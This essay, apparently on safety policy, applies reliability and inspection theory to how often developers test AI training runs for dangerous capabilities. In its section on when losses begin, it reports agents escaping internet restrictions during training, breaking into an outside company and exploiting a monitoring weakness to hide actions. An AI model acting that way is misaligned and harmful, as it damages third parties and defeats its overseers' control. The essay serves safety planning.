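Both jumps and smooth gains occur, and no study has settled which is more common for dangerous capabilities. Smooth gains make each evaluation useful for scheduling the next one, because the result gives the developer some idea of how close the next threshold is. But if a capability can jump, a negative result on Monday is little evidence of what the model can do on Friday, and the developer has to choose evaluation times without that help.

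### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Published results for two checkpoints of the same frontier model are rare, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) has released some for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a second simulated attack that the earlier checkpoint had failed.

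AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model release, which is a good argument for testing between releases. But the two results don't show how fast capability improved, because AISI does not say how much training separates the checkpoints.

The samples are also small. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would account for six or more of those nine successes about 18% of the time. The result on the second attack makes it more likely that the improvement is real, but doesn't show how large it is.

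To estimate the hazard rate λ, a developer needs to know how often models cross a specified threshold per day of training, which even an exact rate of improvement would not show. If the threshold is completing the second attack at least once, these data contain one crossing, at an unknown point in a gap of unknown length. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so completing an attack on them may not be the threshold that matters.

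Trends across many models are another possible source for λ. AISI measures cyber tasks by how long they take an expert, and estimates the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded both trends. A dangerous threshold three doublings away would be 24 months in the future by the November estimate and 14 by the February one. A developer can use such a trend to judge whether a crossing in its next run is plausible, but the institute cautions that the evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

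### What a few past runs can reveal

Unlike a generator manufacturer, an AI developer has only a few past training runs to learn from, and each differs from the last in size, data and methods.

Suppose a developer has completed ten comparable runs without a crossing. If the chance of a crossing in each run is p, the chance of ten runs without one is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 5% when p is about 26%. So at 95% confidence, the developer can rule out only values of p above 26%. Ruling out values above 5% would take 59 comparable runs without a crossing, and ruling out values above 1% would take 299.

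In a 100-day run, a 26% chance corresponds to a λ of 0.0030 per day, for which the square-root rule gives an interval of 5.8 days. The ten runs therefore suggest that the developer need not test more often than every 5.8 days. They set no upper limit on the interval, because they are consistent with a 20% chance of a crossing but also with a zero chance, in which case testing would waste money.

A single past crossing gives only a rough estimate of the hazard rate λ. If a model crossed a threshold on day 60 of an earlier run and the hazard rate was constant, the 95% confidence range for λ is 0.0004 to 0.061 per day. The corresponding intervals between evaluations range from 15 days down to 1.3 days.

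Both calculations assume that the next run is like the earlier ones. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learn skills earlier and more reliably, so a record of no jumps in smaller models probably understates the chance of one in the next run.

### A schedule without a hazard rate

Derman's minimax schedule needs no estimate of λ. The calculation below uses the standard cost formula and assumes that the length of the training run, T, is known.

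The developer plans n evaluations, the last of them at the end of the run. If the crossing comes just after evaluation k, the developer pays for k + 1 evaluations and for the whole gap before the next one:

cost = c(k + 1) + v(tₖ₊₁ − tₖ)

Each gap has a worst cost of this kind, and the largest of them is the worst case for the whole schedule. If one gap has a higher worst cost than the others, the developer can improve the schedule by shortening that gap and lengthening the rest. No further improvement of this kind is possible once the worst costs of all the gaps are equal. Setting the cost for one gap equal to the cost for the gap before it gives

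tₖ₊₁ − tₖ = (tₖ − tₖ₋₁) − c/v

Each gap is therefore c/v shorter than the one before. In the illustrative run, c/v is $0.5 million divided by $10 million per day, which is 0.05 days or 72 minutes. The gaps get shorter because the schedule ends as soon as an evaluation finds the capability. An early crossing saves the cost of all the later evaluations, which makes up for a longer delay in detecting it.

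The gaps have to add up to T, which determines the first one:

first gap = T/n + (n − 1)c/(2v)

The worst-case cost is c plus v times the first gap, so the developer chooses the n that makes the first gap shortest. This n is roughly √(2vT/c). For the illustrative run, it is 63 evaluations, with a first gap of 3.1 days and a last gap of 54 minutes. The worst-case cost is $31.9 million, whichever gap the crossing falls in. A run with no crossing costs $31.5 million, all of it for evaluations.

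The first gap is approximately √(2cT/v). This is the square-root rule with λ = 1/T, so the developer starts by testing as often as it would if it expected one crossing per 100 days. Later gaps follow the same approximate formula, with the time remaining in place of T. A developer who repeated the calculation on day 50 would get almost the same dates for the rest of the run.

Emadi's minimax calculation gave equal gaps between inspections because the number of inspections was fixed in advance and only the largest gap mattered. In Derman's problem, each inspection before detection also adds to the developer's loss.

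### Why nobody would follow it

The 63-evaluation schedule is impractical because it places 18 evaluations in the first 50 days and 45 in the last 50. If each evaluation took three days, as in an earlier example, eleven would be in progress when training ended. If the hazard rate is constant and the chance of a crossing is 20%, the schedule also has an average cost of $29.4 million, more than twice the $13.5 million for 15 evenly spaced evaluations.

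The developer spends that money to protect against a crossing that always comes right after an evaluation, which is very unlikely. The calculation assumes this worst case, as if an opponent had seen the timetable and chosen when the crossing happens. One remedy is to choose the evaluation dates partly at random. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* analyzes a game of this kind, in which an inspector with a fixed number of inspections picks random times and an opponent chooses when the event happens.

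A similar idea can be combined with the continuous density of checks in Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, which also includes a minimax solution. If the timetable has a random offset, a crossing goes undetected for about half a gap on average, whenever it occurs. Equalizing the average costs instead of the worst-case costs lengthens the gaps by a factor of about √2. The developer then needs about 45 evaluations, and the highest average cost is roughly $23 million. This schedule is cheaper, but it still requires far more testing than the square-root rule does.

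The minimax result is still useful as an upper limit. A developer who knew λ(t) exactly could do at least as well as this schedule, so in this model the lowest achievable expected cost is never above $31.9 million, however high the hazard rate.

### The value of one more number

Complete ignorance about λ is an extreme assumption, and later work relaxed it. In Roeloffs's one-percentile model, inspections also stop at a fixed time if no failure has been found, as they would at the end of a training run. *Maintenance when Failure Distribution of Equipment is Only Partially Known* (Kander and Raviv, 1974) added the assumption that the failure rate rises with age. *Minimax inspection strategies for single unit systems* (Beichelt, 1981) covered no knowledge and partial knowledge, with and without replacement of the failed unit. Beichelt's *Minimax Inspection Strategies if Expected System Lifetime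 is Known* assumed that the engineer knows only the average lifetime. *Inspection schedules when the lifetime distribution of a single-unit system is completely unknown* (2001) returned to complete ignorance and used Keller's density to derive four policies, one of which allows for imperfect inspections.

A percentile suits AI better than an average lifetime. Most training runs may never reach a given threshold, so the average time to reach it has little meaning. A developer could at least debate a percentile, such as "a 20% chance by day 100".

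Suppose the developer accepts the 20% figure but has no idea when in the run a crossing would come. The worst possibility is that the whole 20% falls just after one of the evaluations. With n evaluations and a chance p of a crossing, the highest expected cost is

(1 − p)cn + p[c + v × first gap]

The first gap follows the same formula as before, because the developer still wants every gap to have the same worst cost. The best number of evaluations is now only 21. The first gap is 5.3 days, the last is 4.3 days, and the highest expected cost is $19.0 million.

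The table compares this schedule with the others. The third column gives the cost of a run in which the crossing comes at the worst moment. The last column gives the average cost if the chance of a crossing is 20% and the hazard rate is constant.

| Schedule | Gaps | Worst single run | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 evaluations, square-root rule | 6.7 days | $74.2 million | $13.5 million |
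| 21 evaluations, minimax with a 20% chance | 5.3 days, falling to 4.3 | $53.1 million | $14.2 million |
| 45 evaluations, the best even spacing for the worst case | 2.2 days | $44.7 million | $22.4 million |
| 63 evaluations, minimax with no information | 3.1 days, falling to 54 minutes | $31.9 million | $29.4 million |

Going from 15 evaluations to 21 raises the average cost by only about 5% and cuts the worst-case cost by more than a quarter. Beyond 21, reducing the worst-case cost further quickly raises the average cost. A rough estimate of the total chance of a crossing is therefore very useful to a developer, even without information about when the crossing would happen.

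If the developer also knows that the hazard rate never falls, as in Kander and Raviv's model, it can rule out some of the worst timings. If the total chance of a crossing is 20%, the chance of one in the first 50 days is at most 10.6%. The studies of training do not establish that the hazard rate never falls, and the grammar skills in Pythia appeared very early.

### Hillebrandt's case for testing more often late in a run

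Hillebrandt's 2023 proposal also shortens the intervals between evaluations as training goes on. Hillebrandt argues that some capabilities emerge late in training, and that practical abilities lag behind early improvements in a model's prediction error. He also wants developers to test more often before a new model approaches the performance of the last frontier model, because beyond that point nobody knows what to expect. These reasons are unrelated to saving the cost of later evaluations. If an evaluation reveals a discontinuity, he proposes that training stop automatically.

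In inspection theory, these claims mean that λ(t) rises. Suppose a new run catches up with the previous frontier model on day 60, and the entire 20% chance of a crossing is spread evenly over the remaining 40 days. The developer would then schedule nine evaluations about 4.4 days apart, all after day 60. The expected cost would be $8.5 million, compared with $13.5 million for 15 evaluations spread over the whole run.

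That saving depends on no crossing occurring before day 60. A crossing on day 5 would go undetected until day 64 and cost nearly $600 million, so even a 1% chance of one would wipe out the saving. Hillebrandt notes that researchers have found abilities such as arithmetic and deception in very simple models, so they might appear early in training too. A few evaluations in the first 60 days would reduce this risk at little cost.

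He suggests shortening the intervals exponentially once a run has used 10²² operations. Neither detail works well if taken literally. If the first interval is 10 days and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last, the rule requires infinitely many evaluations within 100 days, so it needs a minimum interval. A large run can also pass a fixed compute threshold almost immediately. Hillebrandt proposes a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations for any training run, and a 100-day run of that size would pass 10²² operations after 14 minutes. The performance of the last frontier model is a better trigger because it changes as models improve.

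### Updating the hazard rate after each negative result

A developer with a rough estimate of λ can also revise it during the run. Each evaluation that finds no jump is evidence that λ is low, and Bayes' rule determines how far the estimate should fall.

The algebra is simple if the developer describes its uncertainty about a constant λ with a gamma distribution, which is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ). This represents a belief about as strong as the evidence from a crossings in b days of training, and its average is a/b. For any given λ, the chance of t days without a crossing is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two expressions gives another gamma distribution, with b + t in place of b. After t days without a crossing, the average value of λ is

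λ(t) = a/(b + t)

The estimated hazard falls as the run goes on, even though the true hazard λ is constant. The square-root rule therefore lengthens the interval between evaluations in proportion to √(b + t).

How much the interval grows depends on how confident the developer was in its initial estimate of λ. Setting a = 1 and b = 448 gives an initial λ of about 0.0022 per day, as in the illustrative run. After 100 days of negative results, the estimate falls to 0.0018 and the interval grows only from 6.7 to 7.4 days. A much less confident developer might choose a = 0.1 and b = 44.8, which gives the same initial λ. After the same 100 days, that developer's estimate falls to 0.0007 and the interval grows to 12 days.

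The developer can calculate all these intervals before training starts. The schedule ends at the first positive result, so the only sequence of updates to prepare for is the one in which every result is negative. Updating would change the plan during the run only if the evaluations gave more information than a yes or no.

Bayesian updating lengthens the intervals, whereas both the minimax schedule and Hillebrandt's proposal shorten them. The disagreement with Hillebrandt's proposal is about whether λ stays constant. If the true hazard rises with training, early negative results are weak evidence about later days. Suppose the hazard is t times an unknown constant, and the total hazard over the 100 days still averages 0.22. For the confident developer, the rise in hazard outweighs the evidence from negative results until day 212, long after the run has ended, so the intervals shorten throughout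 the run. For the less confident developer, the estimated hazard peaks on day 67 and then falls.

Negative results from earlier runs can enter the calculation in the same way. At full weight, ten previous 100-day runs without a crossing add 1,000 days to b, and the confident developer would start the next run with an interval of 12 days instead of 6.7. But if the new model is larger and uses a different recipe, the old runs should count for less. At one-fifth weight, they add 200 days, and the starting interval is 8 days. No published data indicate what the weight should be. Larger models have been found to learn skills earlier, which is a reason to keep the weight low when the next model is much bigger than the previous ones.

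## Pricing an evaluation and a late detection

The schedules so far have used invented values for the evaluation cost c ($0.5 million per round) and the late-detection loss v ($10 million per day). Published evidence shows what c consists of and how fast one part of it is growing. There is little evidence on the size of v but more on when the loss begins, and the timing alone can halve the number of evaluations in a schedule.

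### What a round of evaluation costs

A developer pays for the computing power to run the tests, experts' time to conduct and interpret them, elicitation work, and any delay to the training run. Only costs that recur with every round belong in c. The one-time cost of building a test affects whether a developer tests at all, but not how often.

Computing power is the best-documented part. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run language models on three benchmarks, which cover science questions, competition mathematics and software repair. The price of reaching any fixed score fell 5 to 10 times a year. However, the cost of running the best model of the day rose 3 to 18 times a year, because better models were larger and wrote out longer reasoning. A developer testing its newest model faces the rising cost. (The range is rough, since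 only five to seven models per benchmark counted as the best of their day.)

In many cases, the sums are still small next to $0.5 million. Gundlach and colleagues put the cost of the software benchmark at thousands of dollars for some models. But they also cite OpenAI's spending in December 2024 of about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. At that price, 100 tasks with ten attempts at each would cost $3 million.

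No comparable prices for expert time or elicitation seem to be public, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has described the work. According to its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a thorough assessment can involve automated tests, manual tests, technical analysis, expert review and sometimes several attempts to improve elicitation. Early checkpoints may need extra work, because a benchmark might reveal little about a model before fine-tuning. Evaluators would then have to fine-tune every checkpoint they test, but they can reuse prompts and tools across checkpoints.

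Suppose the $0.5 million consists of $100,000 for computing, $250,000 for experts and $150,000 for elicitation. If the computing cost grows by a factor of 3 to 18 in a year and nothing else changes, c rises to between $0.7 million and $2.2 million, and the best interval grows from 6.7 days to between 7.9 and 14 days. A more capable model would probably also have a higher v, which would shorten the interval.

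This split includes nothing for delay, because the evaluators test a copy while training continues. If the developer instead stops the run for one day per round, and a day of training is worth $2 million, c rises to $2.5 million and the best interval to 15 days. Stopping is rarely worthwhile. With tests every 6.7 days, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold since the last test is about 1.5%, so each further day of training during the evaluation adds an expected loss of about $150,000. Stopping costs $2 million a day, so it is worthwhile only if v is above roughly $130 million a day and nobody uses the model during the stop.

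OpenAI recently stopped training for longer than that, but for other reasons. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning while the company tightened security after an incident. Such a pause is a response to a problem, so it belongs with repair costs in the reliability model. If the developer has to pause whenever it finds the crossing, the pause adds the same amount to the cost of every schedule and doesn't change the best interval.

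### Tests that take hours, days and months

A single automated benchmark can finish in hours. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that an assessment made up mostly of such benchmarks takes days. An assessment of whether a model removes a particular obstacle to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills, takes a few days to a couple of weeks. Realistic simulations of an attack take longer.

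One such simulation took about eight weeks, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to carry out tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of the time, without their safety filters. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions, so full attendance would have taken nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time. At an assumed $25 an hour, that is about $600,000 before any laboratory costs.

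The table applies the square-root rule to each kind of test separately, as if it were the only one. The costs are illustrative.

| Test | Time to a result | Cost per round | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | hours to days | $20,000 | 1.3 days |
| Expert assessment | days to two weeks | $0.5 million | 6.7 days |
| Laboratory trial | eight weeks or more | $5 million | 21 days |

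The calculated interval is useless for the laboratory trial because each result takes eight weeks. Even if a developer were willing to pay $5 million every three weeks, it could complete trials during a 100-day run only on checkpoints from the first 44 days, and the model would have changed greatly by the time the results came in. Hong and colleagues published their results on February 18, 2026, almost six months after the last session, though a developer could read its own results sooner.

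The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically, not for every model, and using them to calibrate quicker tests. The trial shows why quick tests need calibrating. Language models were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, yet 5.2% of the participants who had them completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the models' effect on the completion rate runs from a 76% reduction to a 162% increase. An eight-week test is expensive and can still be inconclusive.

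### When the loss begins

The 1963 model counts v from the moment of failure, which is often too early for AI. An AI model that can help a novice make a weapon does no harm of that kind until a novice can access it. The Frontier Model Forum says that misuse by people with few resources typically requires wide deployment, so developers can assess this risk closer to release.

If public release is the only route to harm, an undetected crossing during training costs very little, so the developer can replace the 15 evaluations in the illustrative run with one on the final checkpoint. This costs $0.5 million, compared with an expected $13.5 million for the original problem. The evaluation has to start early enough to finish before the release date and leave the developer time to act on a bad result, which the next section discusses.

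There are at least three ways for the loss to start earlier.

- **Theft.** A foreign intelligence service that steals the weights does not have to wait for the release. The Frontier Model Forum singles out capabilities that would be especially dangerous in the hands of sophisticated adversaries.
- **Internal use.** Staff may use a checkpoint for their own work, with access to the company's code and computers, months before customers see it.
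- **Actions by the model.** In reinforcement learning, the model may run programs and use other tools. If it can get past the limits on what those tools may reach, training itself exposes outsiders to it.

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 make the last two hard to dismiss. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a research model OpenAI used only internally was the main driver of the intrusion. A testing schedule built around public releases would not have included a test of that model.

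The second incident happened during training, on September 20. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

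OpenAI described this incident as "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. Monitoring raised an alert, so it wasn't a hidden failure in the sense used here. The incident is good evidence that a model can reach outside systems before training ends, but it doesn't provide an estimate of v.

Monitoring can reduce v. Unlike an evaluation, which tests what a model can do, monitoring tracks what it is doing, so it may stop the harm even if nobody knew about the capability. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded system adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers (inference means running a model rather than training it) and is meant to issue alerts within 30 minutes. If monitoring prevented three quarters of the loss, v would fall to $2.5 million a day and the best interval would double to 13.4 days.

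That relief depends on the monitoring being hard to evade. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely used software* (2026) reports that a pilot review by two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

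### Testing before each step in exposure

If the loss per day jumps at known moments, evaluations should be timed around those moments. In the simplest case, with one jump, suppose the model trains in isolation until day 60, when staff start using it with access to tools. An undetected crossing costs nothing before day 60 and $10 million a day from then on.

A test on day 60, just before staff get access, finds any crossing from the first 60 days before it has done harm. Earlier tests would prevent no further loss, so the developer can skip them. After day 60 the usual rule applies, with a test every 6.7 days. This schedule uses seven tests and has an expected cost of $5.5 million. Spreading 15 tests evenly over the whole run would cost $9.3 million, because eight of them would come before there was any loss to prevent.

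The test on day 60 is by far the most valuable of the seven. By then there is a 12.5% chance that the model has crossed. Skipping it and first testing on day 67 would raise the expected cost from $5.5 million to $13.4 million.

In practice the loss before a step is seldom zero, so the developer will have tested already and must decide whether to test again. Let x be the number of days since the last test and w the number of days until the next one, and let v now stand for the loss per day after the step. The chance of a crossing since the last test is about λx. An extra test just before the step would save w days of loss from such a crossing, so it is worth its cost if

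λx · v · w > c

If the next test is a full interval τ* away, the square-root rule gives c = λvτ*²/2, and the condition becomes x > τ*/2. The developer should therefore test before each step that raises exposure, unless it has tested within the last half-interval (3.3 days in the example).

Between steps, the interval depends on the current level of exposure. At a loss of $100,000 a day, for a well-guarded model that trains without tools, the rule gives 67 days. At $1 million a day it gives 21 days, and at $10 million a day it gives 6.7 days. Better security therefore allows longer intervals. The developer also has some control over when the steps occur, and can postpone internal use until it has the evaluation results.

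Developers' own policies already contain the beginnings of such a rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that they typically schedule evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to models deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise from a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, goes further by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This treats further training as a step in exposure, which makes sense if the model acts through tools while it learns.

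### Losses that have no price

For some harms, no value of v is defensible. If an undetected capability leads to a pandemic, finding the capability the next morning doesn't limit the damage. In principle, v is the chance per day that the capability causes the catastrophe, multiplied by the size of the catastrophe. Nobody has data on the chance, and people disagree about how to express the size in dollars. If v could be anything from $10 million to $10 billion a day, the square-root rule gives an interval between evaluations of anywhere from 6.7 days to 5 hours.

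A hospital has a similar difficulty in putting a price on a power cut without a working generator. Besides the cheapest policy, Nakagawa therefore worked out a schedule that needs no costs. The engineer chooses a small probability ε and finds the longest checking interval for which the chance that the generator is dead when the power fails stays at or below ε. If repairs take no time and a check leaves the generator as good as new, the condition is

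∫ F(t) αe^(−αt) dt / (1 − e^(−ατ)) ≤ ε

where the integral runs from 0 to τ and α is the rate of power cuts. The left-hand side is an average of the lifetime distribution F(t) over one interval. When the interval is short, every moment in it has nearly the same weight, so α drops out. With a constant hazard rate the average is then λτ/2. The international functional-safety standard IEC 61508 uses the same approximation for protective equipment that stands idle until an emergency.

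In AI training, the power cut corresponds to a moment when a dangerous capability would matter, such as when a thief copies the weights. The developer or a regulator caps the probability that the model has an undetected dangerous capability at such a moment.

A cap of 0.5% can apply to either of two probabilities. If it applies to the chance of a crossing within each interval, λτ, then τ = 0.005/0.00223, or about 2.2 days, and the illustrative run needs 45 evaluations, which cost $22.5 million if there is no crossing. If it applies to the average chance of an undetected crossing over the interval, λτ/2, the interval doubles to about 4.5 days and the run needs 23 evaluations. Anyone who publishes a cap should therefore specify which probability it limits. Under either version, the chance of a crossing during the run is still 20%, because the cap limits only the chance that one has happened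 without anyone knowing.

This method is more sensitive to errors in λ than the square-root rule, because its interval is proportional to 1/λ rather than 1/√λ. If the true hazard rate is four times the estimate, the developer should test four times as often as planned, compared with twice as often under the square-root rule.

A cap also implies a value of v, even if nobody intended one. The square-root rule gives a testing interval of 2.2 days if v is about $89 million a day. Anyone who thinks an undetected capability is much worse than that has reason to want a lower cap.

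Slow tests can make a cap impossible to meet. If evaluators need three days to produce a result, the chance of a crossing in those three days is 0.67%, so even continuous testing would not meet the stricter cap of 0.5%. The developer would need faster tests, or would have to pause training or keep the model isolated until each result arrives.

### Who pays for what

The developer pays nearly all of c, but most of v may fall on other people. The July attack hit a different company, and The Tribune reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity linked to its agents. OpenAI also bore some of the loss through its pauses, but a developer has no automatic reason to count the whole loss when it chooses a schedule.

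If the developer bears a share s of v, its own best interval is τ*/√s. A developer that bears a tenth of the loss will prefer to test every 21 days instead of every 6.7, which raises the total cost to everyone to 74% above the minimum. One that bears a hundredth will prefer to test every 67 days, at five times the minimum cost. These shares are illustrative, and a developer that expects an incident to ruin its reputation might bear much more.

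Competition can widen the gap from the other side. Part of what a developer loses through delay is its lead over rivals, and the rivals gain from that. If half of the $0.5 million is a loss of this kind, the cost to society is only $0.25 million and the best interval for society is 4.7 days. (This assumes that it makes no difference to the public which company is ahead.)

The cost of responding to a crossing can also discourage testing. An 11-day pause at $2 million a day costs $22 million. A developer that bears $1 million of the daily loss from an undetected crossing saves money by finding it only if the capability would otherwise have gone unnoticed for more than 22 days. If the developer expects to avoid the pause by not looking, its cheapest option may be to run no tests.

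Legal liability would raise the developer's share of v and so shorten its preferred interval. A regulator's cap on the interval avoids the problem of shares, because it is calculated without c or v. The cap does depend on λ, however, and if the developer supplies the estimate of λ, it has an incentive to make it low, since halving the estimate doubles the permitted interval.

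## Setting warning levels that leave time to respond

Every schedule calculated so far detects a crossing only after it has happened. In the illustrative run, the square-root schedule leaves the average crossing undetected for 3.3 days. A developer would rather stop the run or tighten security before the model crosses the threshold. To do that, the developer needs a warning level, which is a lower level of capability that the model passes first, and enough time between the two levels to act. Maintenance engineers have studied the same problem since the 1970s, because many machines show signs of trouble before they break.

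### Defects that appear before failures

The delay-time model divides a machine's life into two stages. The machine has no defect in the first stage, and in the second it still works but has a defect that an inspector could notice from signs such as vibration or an unusual noise. The delay time is the length of the second stage, which ends when the machine fails. An inspection during this stage lets the engineer repair the machine before it breaks. In *Delay Time Modelling*, Wang traces the idea to a 1976 paper by Christer on building maintenance, and its first industrial use to Christer and Waller in 1984.

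Maintenance staff also call this period the P-F interval, where P stands for potential failure and F for functional failure. The term comes from John Moubray's book *RCM II*, according to Assetivity's *Is the PF Interval relevant in the world of big data?*. Wang points out that Moubray assumes a constant interval, whereas Christer's delay time is random.

For an AI developer, P is the warning level, F is the crossing, and the warning window is the time or compute between them.

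The length of the window depends on the inspector as well as the machine. In one of Wang's examples, a car's exhaust falls off because a bracket has corroded. Drivers don't normally look under the car, so the driver gets almost no warning, but a mechanic could have spotted the corrosion weeks or months earlier. Similarly, an AI developer can lengthen its window by improving elicitation or testing for a skill that appears earlier.

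The delay-time model assumes that operators notice a breakdown at once. This assumption does not carry over to AI, because the crossing of a capability threshold stays hidden, as failures do in the 1963 model. A developer who misses the warning therefore gets no automatic second signal and has to wait for a later evaluation or an incident to reveal the crossing.

### How the window limits the interval

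Suppose the warning window always lasts h days, and the developer needs r days to get a test result and act on it. In the worst case, the model passes the warning level just after an evaluation. The next evaluation comes τ days later, and the developer finishes responding r days after that. The response is in time only if τ + r is no more than h, so

τ ≤ h − r

Assetivity's *Introduction to the PF interval* gives the same rule for machines. With a 10-day window and a 3-day response time, the developer must test at least every 7 days.

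The 15 evaluations in the illustrative run are 6.7 days apart, so they meet this condition. If every crossing has a ten-day window and every test is accurate, the developer always acts in time. The expected loss from late detection, about $6.7 million, disappears. The evaluations then cost at most $7.5 million, compared with a total of $13.5 million without a warning level. (Neither figure includes the cost of the response.)

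A common rule of thumb in maintenance is to inspect at half the P-F interval, which would be every five days here. That is safe only if the response takes five days or less. If it takes six, the developer has to test every four days.

The time needed to respond depends on what the developer plans to do. A two-week expert assessment cannot finish in a ten-day window, however often the developer starts one. Building new safeguards could take months. Stopping the run can be quick, and it keeps the model from learning more while the developer builds the safeguards. A pause does not stop people from finding better ways to prompt existing checkpoints, so it slows the approach to the threshold but may not halt it.

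One test in the window is not enough if tests can miss the warning. Wang writes that the delay-time case studies did not support the assumption that inspections are perfect. If each test misses the warning with probability β, independently of the others, then n tests all miss it with probability βⁿ.

The US Naval Air Systems Command uses this reasoning for aircraft, according to Reliabilityweb's *RCM On-Condition Task Interval Determination*. Its formula divides the P-F interval by

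n = ln(P)/ln(1 − θ)

where θ is the chance that one inspection detects the defect and P is the acceptable chance that all of them miss it. The article's example is a structure held together by 12 hidden bolts, which could collapse two years after the first bolt starts to loosen. An inspection has a 90% chance of detecting a loose bolt, and the owner accepts a risk of 1 in 100,000. The formula gives five inspections in two years, or one every five months, where the half-interval rule would give one a year.

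The article treats the 1 in 100,000 as the yearly chance of a collapse. However, the formula only limits the chance of missing a defect that already exists, so the yearly chance is lower unless bolts come loose every year. Similarly, if there is a 20% chance of a crossing during an AI training run and a 3% chance of missing the warning, the overall chance of an unannounced crossing is 0.6%.

Suppose each evaluation misses the warning 30% of the time, and the developer wants at most a 3% chance of missing it altogether. The formula gives 2.9 evaluations, which rounds up to three. All three must fit into the seven days before it is too late to respond, so the interval between evaluations is at most 2.3 days.

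At $0.5 million per round, the run's 43 evaluations would cost $21.5 million. But a test for the warning level can be much simpler than a test for the dangerous capability. With the automated benchmarks from an earlier example, at $20,000 per round, the same schedule would cost $0.86 million. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) allowed for a simple multiple-choice test first, followed by a more thorough one only if the model did well. The weak point is the assumption that rounds are independent, since a benchmark that misses a skill in one round may well miss it in the next.

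A developer could instead set the warning level lower and keep the longer interval. Three evaluations 6.7 days apart, plus three days to respond, require a window of 23 days. However, a lower warning level will also flag more models that would never have reached the dangerous level.

### Windows of uncertain length

These limits assume that the window always has the same length. Let G(x) be the probability that it is shorter than x days. If the model is equally likely to pass the warning level at any moment between two evaluations, the share of crossings that come before the developer can respond is

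late share = (1/τ) ∫ G(x) dx

where the integral runs from r to r + τ. Wang's formula for the expected number of breakdowns between inspections uses the same integral, without the response time.

Engineers often describe the delay time with an exponential distribution, in which short windows are more common than long ones. With an average window of m days, the formula becomes

late share = 1 − e^(−r/m) · (m/τ) · (1 − e^(−τ/m))

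If the developer tests once per average window (τ = m) and can respond instantly (r = 0), the late share is 1/e, so about 37% of crossings come before any evaluation could detect the warning.

The table shows how much the distribution matters. In every case, the average window is 10 days, the response takes 3 days, and the tests are perfect.

| Length of the window | Test every 7 days | Test every 2.3 days | Test continuously |
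|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 days | 0% late | 0% | 0% |
| Between 5 and 15 days, all equally likely | 18% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Exponential | 47% | 34% | 26% |

If window lengths are exponentially distributed, 26% of windows last less than three days, which is too short for the developer to respond even with continuous testing. To reduce the share of late responses below 5%, the developer would have to respond within about 12 hours or find a warning level with an average window of at least 58 days.

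The exponential distribution fitted the data in one of Wang's case studies, on two kinds of pump at an English teaching hospital, so it may not be too pessimistic. Defects in the infusion pumps took an average of 57 days to cause a failure. The hospital checked the pumps every six months, but the model's best interval was about 30 days. By the formula above, a six-monthly check comes too late for about 70% of defects, and a 30-day check for about 22%. Each check cost £15 and each failure about £2,000, so preventing every failure wasn't worthwhile. Wang warns that the failure cost was extremely difficult to estimate, and that a different figure would have changed the recommendation.

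Estimating the window is difficult in maintenance too. Christer and Waller asked technicians at each repair how long ago an inspector could have noticed the defect and, if the machine was still working, how much longer the repair could have waited. Wang reports that experts find such estimates extremely hard because nobody normally observes the delay time. In *Modelling maintenance practice of production plant using the delay-time concept*, Christer, Wang and colleagues instead inferred it from a copper products manufacturer's records of failures and of defects found at inspections.

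An AI developer can measure past windows more directly, by using saved checkpoints to find when the model reached the warning level and when it crossed the threshold. Each crossing gives one measured window. If no model has yet reached a capability, the developer has to estimate its window from those of other capabilities, which may be different.

### The compute rules of 2023 and 2024

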